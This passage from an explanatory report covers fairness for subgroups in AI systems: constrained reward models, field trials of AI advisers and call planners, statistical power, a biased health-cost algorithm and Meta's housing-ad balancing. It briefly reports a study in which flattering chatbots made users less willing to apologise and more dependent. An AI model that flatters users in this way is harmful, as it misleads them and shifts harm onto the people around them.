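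The BBQ comparison was with the original language model rather than an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement could come from the data. Limiting the accuracy gap can also lead to levelling down, because a reward model can meet the limit by predicting the best-served group's choices less accurately. But in a test on US employment records, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9% while the gap between groups fell from 3.7 points to 0.7.

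### A Nash term for accurate answers

Some things should be the same for everyone whatever their preferences. If a chatbot adapts its style to the user, the facts should stay correct, but Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, cite earlier work in which one model answered 62% of questions correctly in the persona of an Obama supporter and 54% in that of a Trump supporter. Their method trains a model to give accurate answers to every group while still adapting its style. For groups with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_m$, it maximises the average of

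$$R_i + \lambda \log(R_i + \epsilon)$$

The second part is the Nash term, the logarithmic form of the Nash product. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm defined when a reward is zero.

To create training data, eight copies of Qwen3-4B answered the same question for users from different social groups, compared results and revised their answers over up to four turns. Language models wrote the user profiles, which covered 75 groups. Nguyen and colleagues then trained the model with and without the Nash term and tested it on StereoSet, which measures social stereotypes, and MMLU-Pro, which measures general knowledge:

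| | StereoSet, average | StereoSet, worst group | MMLU-Pro, average | MMLU-Pro, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32% | 22% | 77% | 71% |
| Trained without the Nash term | 71% | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trained with it | 79% | 77% | 81% | 80% |

On MMLU-Pro, training without the Nash term raised the average by 2 points but did not help the worst-served group. Training with the term raised both the average and that group's score, so there was no trade-off, as the theory suggests for decisions where places are not scarce.

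The reward also penalizes any difference between a group's accuracy and the average, in either direction. If only one of eight groups gets a correct answer, that group incurs half of the total penalty. Leaving aside style and the Nash term, if the penalty's weight exceeds about 0.57, the total reward is higher when all eight answers are wrong than when one is correct. The reported results show no such levelling down.

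The gap between groups can also be misleading in evaluation. On MMLU-Pro, when the prompt specified a style, the full method's accuracy for its worst-served group was 7 points below its average. The gap was only 2 points for a simpler method that writes a neutral answer first and then adapts it. But the full method was more accurate on average, 83% against 77%, and very slightly more accurate for the worst-served group.

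### Matching preferences and improving lives

All these methods equalise how well a model matches each group's preferences, or how accurate its scores or answers are, but none measures how people fare afterwards. In the simulated shop, for example, applying the max-min rule to customers' first ratings would have protected the group least pleased with the chat, whether or not the chatbot had misled them.

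Fairness in preferences can even create a gap in outcomes. Imagine a tutoring chatbot for two groups of pupils. Group A likes explanations, while group B would rather have the answer. The figures are invented:

| | A's approval | B's approval | A's gain in test score | B's gain in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for everyone | 80% | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Each group gets what it prefers | 80% | 80% | 10 points | 4 points |

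The second policy is much fairer when judged by preferences, but it leaves B behind on test scores. The pupils may have good reasons for wanting the answer, such as being short of time, and matching their preferences at least avoids imposing someone else's idea of what is good for them. But a developer who wants to claim that a system benefits every group has to measure the benefit to each group.

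As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a language model trained on measured life outcomes under a subgroup constraint. A company may have tried it privately, and a small study would be easy to miss. The closest work trains on expert standards for good care. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview simulated psychiatric patients. Another model graded each conversation against a clinical checklist, and the grade became the reward.

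Psychiatrists then played patients in 60 pairs of interviews, one with the trained model and one with the original. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the trained one in 77% of pairs. In a separate test with difficult simulated patients, the share of cases in which the model underestimated an urgent risk fell from 30.5% to 12.9%. The trained model still recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in fewer than half of the interviews with psychiatrists.

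Schmidgall and colleagues state that these results don't show outcomes in real care. The reward covers diagnosis, communication and safety, and has no minimum for any group of patients. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original. A psychiatrist playing a patient will complete an interview that long, but some real patients would give up, and they might be the most unwell.

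In principle, a developer could apply the methods in this section to outcomes by replacing each group's reward model with one that predicts its members' later health or employment, then using the same max-min rule or adaptive weights. Getting enough data would be difficult. Each simulated rater in Gopinadh and colleagues' study judged 15 to 18 prompts, whereas a person who answers a follow-up survey after three months provides a single outcome for a whole series of conversations.

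## Field trials that measured outcomes by subgroup

Several research teams have given an AI system to randomly chosen people, or used one to allocate help, and then measured the results. In one trial in Kenya, the average effect was close to zero, but half of the participants did worse.

### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. The researchers gave a random half of them an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, and sent the rest a standard business guide. In four surveys over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit, which the researchers combined into a single index. They also split the owners at the median by how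 well their businesses had done before the trial:

| Owners | Effect on the index, in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Weaker businesses | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger businesses | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

These figures come from the working paper. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for the stronger ones. The gain is less certain because earnings vary much more among stronger businesses.

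Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that the assistant made little difference. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the assistant costs only a few dollars per person once developed. At that price, a charity or government might well have offered it to everyone.

Whether that would be acceptable depends on the rule. Suppose the effects are exactly −10% and +15%. The Nash product is higher if everyone gets the assistant than if nobody does, because 0.90 × 1.15 is slightly more than 1. A no-harm constraint rules out giving it to everyone, but allows the planner to offer it only to stronger businesses. That would raise the average gain per business from 2.5% to 7.5%, so a planner who knew the results by subgroup would prefer it even without a constraint. But it would widen the gap between the two halves, and a rule requiring equal access would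 forbid it.

Otis and colleagues had also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with everyone else. Neither comparison showed a clear difference. A constraint that covered only gender could therefore have missed the harm, which fell on a group that few lists of protected attributes would include.

To find out why the effects differed, the researchers examined the owners' messages, the assistant's replies and the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and a program trained to tell the groups apart by their questions did no better than guessing. But the average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and the two groups seem to have acted on different ones. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ideas, such as cutting prices or buying advertising. Without the assistant, 39% of them mentioned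 such changes, and the assistant raised that by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often chose ideas that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

If this explanation is right, scoring the assistant's replies would not have prevented the harm. A reward model would have given similar scores to the replies each group received, because the replies were similar, and an audit of how the assistant treated each group would have found nothing wrong. The difference appeared only in the owners' later revenue and profit. Holtz thinks that people need some expertise of their own to use AI advice well, and cites some evidence that human coaches can help those who lack it.

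### Where weaker performers gained most

Earlier experiments with generative AI at work had mostly found the opposite. Otis and colleagues note that the weakest performers usually gained the most in tasks such as customer support and business writing.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, found the same in tutoring. Their tool suggests replies that a tutor can use when a pupil makes a mistake in maths. For seven weeks, they gave it to a random half of 783 online tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 at US schools serving many low-income families. Pupils had to pass a short test at the end of a lesson before moving on to the next topic. These are the shares of sessions in which they passed:

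| | Tutors without the tool | Tutors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Least experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |
| Lowest-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |

With the tool, pupils of the lowest-rated tutors did at least as well as pupils of the highest-rated tutors without it. The estimated gains are imprecise, though. The overall gain was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3. If the lowest-rated tutors taught a third of the sessions, the gain in their sessions was about 7.5 points larger than in the others, with a margin of error of about 6.

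The subgroups here are groups of tutors. Pupils worked with whichever tutor was free, so these results don't show whether poorer pupils gained more or less than richer ones. The lesson test is also only a proxy for lasting knowledge. Wang and colleagues had planned to use end-of-year test scores as their main outcome, but these showed no significant improvement. Most pupils had switched between tutors with and without the tool, which made any effect on those scores hard to detect.

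Otis and colleagues suggest a reason why weaker performers gained in some trials and lost in theirs. When a task is narrow and nearly all the suggestions are good, a weak performer benefits from almost any of them. Tutor CoPilot fits this description. It offers a few replies at a time, based on how experienced teachers respond to mistakes. The Kenyan owners, however, had to choose from advice of very mixed quality on topics from crop pests to debt.

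People screen advice to some extent. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants followed moral advice less often when an AI justified it badly. Before releasing an assistant for open-ended decisions, a designer should still check how it affects the people least able to recognise bad advice. Two trials with different tasks and outcomes can't establish a general rule, but they show that a designer can't assume AI will help weaker performers most.

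### Phone calls to mothers in India

The planner that schedules calls for Armman, the Indian maternal-health charity, is closer to the systems in which fairness constraints would apply, because it allocates scarce help. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups for seven weeks. All of them received the usual recorded messages. In two of the groups, staff also called about 225 mothers a week, chosen by the planner in one group and by order of enrolment in the other.

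Listening usually declines over time, so the researchers measured how far the number of listeners had fallen since the start, and added up the weekly figures:

| Calls | Total decline, in mother-weeks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,944 | |
| In order of enrolment | 1,843 | 5% |
| Chosen by the planner | 1,322 | 32% |

Each call chosen by the planner saved about 0.4 weeks of listening, while each call made in order of enrolment saved less than 0.1. The difference between the planner and no calls had a p-value of 0.044, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 4.4% of the time if the calls had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. The difference between the planner and calls in order of enrolment had a p-value of 0.098, so the planner's advantage over that simple rule is less certain.

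The planner did better by being selective. It sorted mothers into 40 clusters by how they were likely to behave, and in the first week it chose mothers from only four of them, while calls in order of enrolment reached 20. The planner might violate a no-harm constraint if the baseline is calls in order of enrolment, because mothers in the other clusters lost some of their chance of a call. No mother lost anything compared with a baseline of no calls.

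Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a second trial with 9,000 mothers, in which staff made calls for six weeks. The trial tested a new planner trained directly on how much listening its choices were likely to produce, instead of on how accurately it predicted each mother's behaviour. The new planner reduced the decline in listening by 31%, compared with 10% for a planner trained on predictive accuracy. The older approach had achieved 32% in the first trial, so a single trial can be a poor guide to how well a system will work next time.

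Listening matters only if it improves health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, looked for such an effect in a trial with 34,453 registered mothers. Interviewers who didn't know who had received a call later surveyed about 1,550 of them. The clearest differences were:

| | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24% | 31% | 0.041 |
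| Still taking iron after the birth | 23% | 28% | 0.098 |
| "Correct" answer about the baby's birth weight | 77% | 84% | 0.008 |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The table leaves out the last of three cohorts, in which Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant difference. They think mothers in that cohort already listened more, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. The called group also includes only mothers who answered, about three quarters of those the planner chose, while the comparison group includes some who would not have answered. Mothers who answer such calls may be more likely to take supplements anyway.

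The difference in birth-weight answers, which Dasgupta and colleagues treat as a sign of knowledge, may partly reflect how heavy the babies were. They counted an answer as correct if the weight was 2.5 or more, and 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight.

None of these three papers reports effects by income or education, although Armman records both. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) mentions that the team measured them for fairness testing. Breaking down the results by income and education would be useful because Armman's risk score depends partly on them and, according to Jain and colleagues, is closely related to later health. But about 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line, so a breakdown by income would mostly compare poor mothers with even poorer ones.

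### Personal advice and well-being

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Discussing a problem slightly lowered well-being straight after the conversation, but the groups' well-being did not detectably differ at the follow-up.

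Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. These users also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than users whose chatbot lacked it, but no higher than people who had talked about hobbies.

Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, so bad advice from a chatbot would probably harm these groups more. This doesn't mean that the advice they received harmed them.

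Luettgau and colleagues also checked for harm to individuals that the average would not show. In each condition, about 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rate was similar for people who had talked about hobbies. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of two or three percentage points. The rates would also be similar if the advice harmed some people and protected just as many others. The researchers filtered out replies that seemed harmful, so an ordinary chatbot might do worse.

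A system can also harm people who never use it. According to Anderson and colleagues, the flattering models in Myra Cheng and colleagues' experiments, published in *Science* in 2026, made participants less inclined to apologise and more dependent on the system. The finding about apologies concerns intentions, but if participants acted on them, some of the harm would fall on their partners, friends and colleagues. A constraint that compared only groups of users would not protect these people.

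### How large a trial has to be

Suppose a system changes a group's employment rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold, the trial needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

members of that group with the system, and as many without it. For a group that starts at 50%, this gives:

| Fall in the group's employment rate | Members of the group needed | Total if the group is half the trial | Total if the group is a tenth of the trial |
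|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 770 | 1,540 | 7,700 |
| 5 points | 3,120 | 6,240 | 31,200 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 39,200 | 196,000 |

In the job-placement example, older people made up a tenth of all clients, and policy A lowered their employment rate from 50% to 40%. A trial that recruited clients in their usual proportions would need 7,700 people to detect this loss. If half of the participants were older, 1,540 would be enough. A designer who already suspects which group might lose out can therefore run a much smaller trial by recruiting a larger share of participants from that group.

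Detecting a difference in how two halves of a population respond takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. This is because the estimate for each half uses only half the data, and the errors in both estimates affect the difference between them.

The Kenyan trial's estimate for weaker businesses was fairly precise, even though only about 160 of them had the assistant and about 160 did not. Detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would normally take about 1,900 people in each group. The estimate was precise partly because the earnings of weaker businesses vary much less than those of the whole sample. The researchers also surveyed each business three times before the trial and usually four times afterwards, which removed much of the random variation.

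Mate and colleagues had far more participants, but still too few to break the results down into several groups. The planner's effect on listening was about twice its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. If they had divided the mothers into four equal groups by income and found the same effect in each, each effect would have been about as large as its standard error, too small to distinguish from zero.

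### Why searching many subgroups produces false alarms

With enough subgroups, some will appear to lose even if the system harms nobody. At the usual threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in $k$ independent tests is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This is 14% for three tests, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred.

The worst subgroup result also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a system has no effect on any of twenty groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the group with the lowest estimate will appear to lose about 9 points. A developer who retrained the system to help that group would be responding to chance variation, possibly at the expense of groups with real needs. The same risk applies to any training method that puts extra weight on whichever group has the worst results.

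A common safeguard is to raise the p-values according to how many tests the researchers ran. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Otis and colleagues used, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. They had three planned comparisons:

| Comparison | Original p-value | Calculation | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
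| Weaker and stronger businesses | 0.01 | 0.01 × 3 / 1 | 0.03 |
| Men and women | 0.24 | 0.24 × 3 / 2 | 0.36 |
| Frequent users of ChatGPT and others | 0.52 | 0.52 × 3 / 3 | 0.52 |

The difference between weaker and stronger businesses remains significant after correcting for the number of characteristics tested. If the researchers had tested twenty characteristics instead, the corrected p-value could have been as high as 0.20, and the same data would have been inconclusive. They had also registered their main comparisons before they knew the assistant's effects, so they couldn't pick the most striking subgroup afterwards.

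Testing many outcomes causes the same problem. Dasgupta and colleagues compared answers to 22 questions and found two p-values below 0.05. If the calls had made no difference and the answers were independent, two or more such results would appear about 30% of the time. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the smallest p-value rises from 0.008 to about 0.18. These answers alone are not strong evidence that the calls improved health, though they may well have.

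Correcting for multiple tests makes real harm harder to detect. The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and strict, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty subgroups, this nearly doubles the number of people needed in each to detect a given loss. A designer therefore has to decide whether it is worse to release a harmful system or to block a safe one. A small trial can rarely prove either that a system harms a group or that it doesn't. Almost any system will pass if a company may release it unless a trial proves harm, and almost none will pass if the company must prove that no group loses, as in the high-confidence methods of Thomas and colleagues.

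Researchers can also search for subgroups in one part of the data and test them in another. Otis and colleagues did this by predicting who would gain from the assistant and checking the predictions on other participants. The half with the lower predicted effects lost about 0.27 standard deviations, while the other half gained about 0.35. Stronger businesses were much more common in the half that gained, which supports the original comparison. This method can find harmed groups that researchers did not specify in advance, but it needs enough data for both steps.

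### Testing a constraint

None of these trials tested a subgroup constraint. They compared an AI system with either no system or a simple alternative, such as making calls in order of enrolment. Jain and colleagues came closest to a constraint by changing the planner's rewards to favour particular groups, but their results come from a simulation based on past records.

A direct test would randomly assign people to existing practice, an unconstrained system or the same system with a constraint. Comparing the constrained system with existing practice would show whether any group fell below its baseline. Comparing the two systems would show how much the constraint reduced total benefit.

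A fairness constraint's effect on total employment would probably be much harder to measure than its protection of a subgroup. In most of Freund and colleagues' reruns of refugee placements, the floors reduced total employment by at most about 2%. If half of the people would otherwise have found work, that means a fall from 50% to 49%, and a trial would need about 39,000 people under each system to detect it. But if the constraint prevented a ten-percentage-point loss for one group, a trial could detect that with about 390 members of the group under each system.

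## Systems and incentive schemes in use

Organisations have enforced targets for subgroups on a large scale, mostly without trials. For over a decade, US law held schools accountable for the results of every large subgroup of pupils, and in 2023 Meta began using a trained system to balance who sees housing ads. Such targets work only if the measure means the same thing in every group, which was not true of an algorithm that US health systems use to allocate extra care.

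### Health costs as a measure of need

One algorithm used in US health care gives each patient a risk score, which health systems use to select people for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, where anyone scoring in the top 3% automatically became a candidate for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

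The algorithm had no information about race. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to explain the difference, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

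To see how much this mattered, they simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two in line were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, so 46.5% assumes perfect foresight. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms that had to make real predictions. These are the results for the 3% of patients each one ranked highest:

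| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of flagged patients and identified more of the illness, though it missed some of the most expensive patients. Doctors, who made the final decisions, corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

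### Why a constraint on the index would not have helped

Suppose an index overstates the average outcome of group $g$ by $m_g$. A floor of $b$ on the index then guarantees only that

$$\bar{Y}_g \geq b - m_g$$

If low spending makes Black patients look 8 points healthier than they are on a 100-point index, a floor of 60 allows their true average to fall to 52. A max-min rule, which gives priority to the group with the lowest score, could favor the wrong group. If the true averages were 52 for Black patients and 58 for white patients, the index would show 60 and 58, and white patients would get priority.

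A no-harm constraint is less vulnerable, because a constant error cancels out when the designer compares a group with its own past. But a system can improve the index by making the error larger. If it made appointments harder to get, spending would fall and patients would look healthier.

Parity metrics would not have revealed the problem either. The scores already predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Requiring equal selection rates (demographic parity) would have made the problem worse by reducing Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 11.9%, their share of the sample.

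The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new version still didn't use race. The researchers hoped the company would include such improvements in a later product, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation of what it released.

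Illness counts are also imperfect. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, which could bias the new index in the same direction as the old one. Obermeyer and colleagues partly address this with laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. In addition, the programme is meant to help the patients who will benefit most, and they may not be the sickest. Similarly, the poorest Kenyan households were often not the ones that gained most from cash.

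Later work offers some help to developers who have only a biased measure. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic copy of the hospital's data. The first used all the available information, and the second used only current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The second model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so including it makes the model better at predicting cost, which is the wrong target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the AEquity tool could identify the less biased outcome measure from a sample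 of only 1,024 patients.

A federal rule issued in 2024 required health providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. These checks can still miss a badly chosen index. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit which starts after an institution has picked the objective may simply certify that objective. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what the alternatives were and why each proxy is reasonable. Auditors would then have had to ask whether health costs were a reasonable proxy for illness, although they would still have needed data on illness to answer.

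### How Meta balances housing ads

An advertiser can target a housing ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group, because the platform's algorithms show it more often to people they predict will click. In June 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case accusing it of discriminatory advertising and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, says Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to US employment and credit ads that October.

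"Variance" here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. For each ad, it is

$$V = \frac{1}{2} \sum_g |d_g - e_g|$$

where $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the ad's views, which advertisers call impressions, and $e_g$ is the group's share of the baseline. If the baseline is half men and half women, and men receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. That is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race, with four racial categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

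The system works through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a controller can raise a housing ad's bid for a particular user or leave it alone, and that Meta can also let it lower bids. The controller sees a numerical summary of the user and which groups the ad has so far under-served. It doesn't see the user's sex or race. Its reward at the end of each training episode is

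$$R = -\sum_g \operatorname{sign}(v_g)\, \Delta n_g$$

where $\Delta n_g$ is the number of views that group $g$ gained during the episode, and $v_g$ is the group's share of views minus its share of the baseline when the episode began. Each view by a member of an under-served group therefore adds 1, and each view by a member of an over-served group subtracts 1. If women are under-served and gain 60 views while men gain 40, the reward is 20. It is also 20 if women gain 30 and men 10, so the controller gets no credit for showing the ad to more people overall. Meta trains separate controllers for sex and race on past data, then combines them with fixed rules.

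Users tell Meta their sex but usually not their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain area. The chance that someone with that surname in that area is Black is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} = 67\%$$

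Meta uses a 50% threshold, so it would count this person as Black. It also adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

Mistakes in these estimates tend to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose there are two groups, the estimates are right for 80% of each, and the mistakes are unrelated to who sees the ad. A true variance of 15% would then be measured as about 9%, and the ad would pass a 10% limit that it actually exceeds.

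### What the official reviewer found

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays below a limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares them with the results for May to August 2024:

| Group and limit | Required, ads with 300 or more views | Achieved | Required, ads with over 1,000 views | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
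| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied. The figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for race, and that the privacy noise could sometimes make coverage look better. It considered the threshold reasonable and concluded that none of its concerns affected compliance in this period.

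### Who pays for balanced ads

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, hair care, university courses and insurance. In each pair, they labelled one ad as housing, which switches the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race.

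The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. However, Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that used the system. This meant those ads were bound to look fairly close to the baseline. The test shows that the system makes different ads reach similar audiences, but not that these audiences match the one Meta is supposed to aim for.

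Their findings on reach and cost don't depend on the baseline. Ads that used the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. For the hair product, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women, both groups' reach fell in four of six comparisons, a case of levelling down. This is unsurprising because the reward formula treats withholding a view from an over-served group the same as adding one for an under-served group. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so competing advertisers may explain part of any single result, but the pattern held across most pairs.

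To test whether the loss of reach was avoidable, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did on the same budget. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, so this method isn't yet a replacement for Meta's system, but the result is good evidence that a fairer system need not reach fewer people.

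The baseline has two weaknesses. It counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also weights each eligible person by how many ads of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. If 100 men saw 300 ads each and 100 women saw 200 each, the baseline is 60% male, and an ad that gives men 60% of its views has a variance of zero. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends goals that don't depend on past ad delivery. It also notes that the system doesn't account for combinations such as Black women, or for characteristics such as disability.

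Coverage also has a loophole, because an ad with a thousand views counts as much as one with a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most views unbalanced. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta does this, but the reviewer doesn't check for it.

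They found a weaker effect for employment and credit ads, where Meta applies the system voluntarily. Black users made up 43–44% of the hair ad's audience when it was labelled as housing, 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 60–65% without the system. This comes from one ad repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets strengthened the system's effect.

Even perfectly balanced ad views wouldn't guarantee equal access to housing, because someone who sees an ad still has to apply, pass a credit check and persuade a landlord, and discrimination can occur at any of these steps. Neither Meta nor its critics measured whether people who saw the ads found housing.

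Court oversight under the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta may now change or abandon the system, although the Fair Housing Act still forbids discrimination in housing ads.

### What the law allows developers to do with group data

Splitting budgets by race would probably carry more legal risk than Meta's current method, which measures race only in aggregate. US law is generally strictest about decisions that depend on a person's group. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin, although separate cut-offs are the easiest way to satisfy many parity constraints. Except for mortgages, lenders usually can't ask about race or sex, which makes it hard for them to check their own models. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious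 university admissions.

Courts have not yet settled whether using group data only during training counts as different treatment. A developer could use race to set Lagrange multipliers, then release a model that doesn't take race as an input. One argument is that nobody is treated differently, because every applicant faces the same rule. The opposing argument is that the developer chose the rule partly for its racial effects. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion test because of its results by race.

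Federal pressure to look for such disparities has weakened. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral on paper but harm one group more. That December, the Justice Department repealed its regulations against such effects in programmes it funds. People can still sue over such effects under the employment and housing statutes. Floors for groups defined by income, education or region face far fewer legal obstacles, so they may be the easiest subgroup constraints to adopt in the United States.

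In the European Union, the main obstacle is data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but treats age and sex as ordinary personal data. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use this restricted data to detect and correct bias, if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. Correcting a model that underestimates one group's needs fits this purpose well. It is less clear whether "correcting bias" includes raising a disadvantaged group's outcomes when the predictions are already accurate.

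The exception is part of the rules for high-risk systems, and Ragnedda and Ruiu report that a political agreement has postponed the relevant requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader exception that would also cover other AI systems. Permission to process data doesn't determine how a system may use that data in decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, but only if individual circumstances can override the preference.

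### Subgroup targets in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, is probably the largest experiment with group floors. States had to test pupils in reading and maths every year from grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, and decide which scores counted as proficient. A school made "adequate yearly progress" if, in each subject,

$$\frac{\text{proficient pupils in } g}{\text{tested pupils in } g} \geq a_t \quad \text{for every subgroup } g \text{ of at least } n_{\min} \text{ pupils}$$

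The target $a_t$ had to reach 100% by 2014. It applied to the school as a whole and to each subgroup, which were the main racial and ethnic groups, pupils from poor families, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. A group that fell short could still pass by reducing its share of non-proficient pupils by a tenth in a year. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced growing penalties if they kept failing. They first had to let pupils transfer, then pay for tutoring, and eventually replace staff or reorganise.

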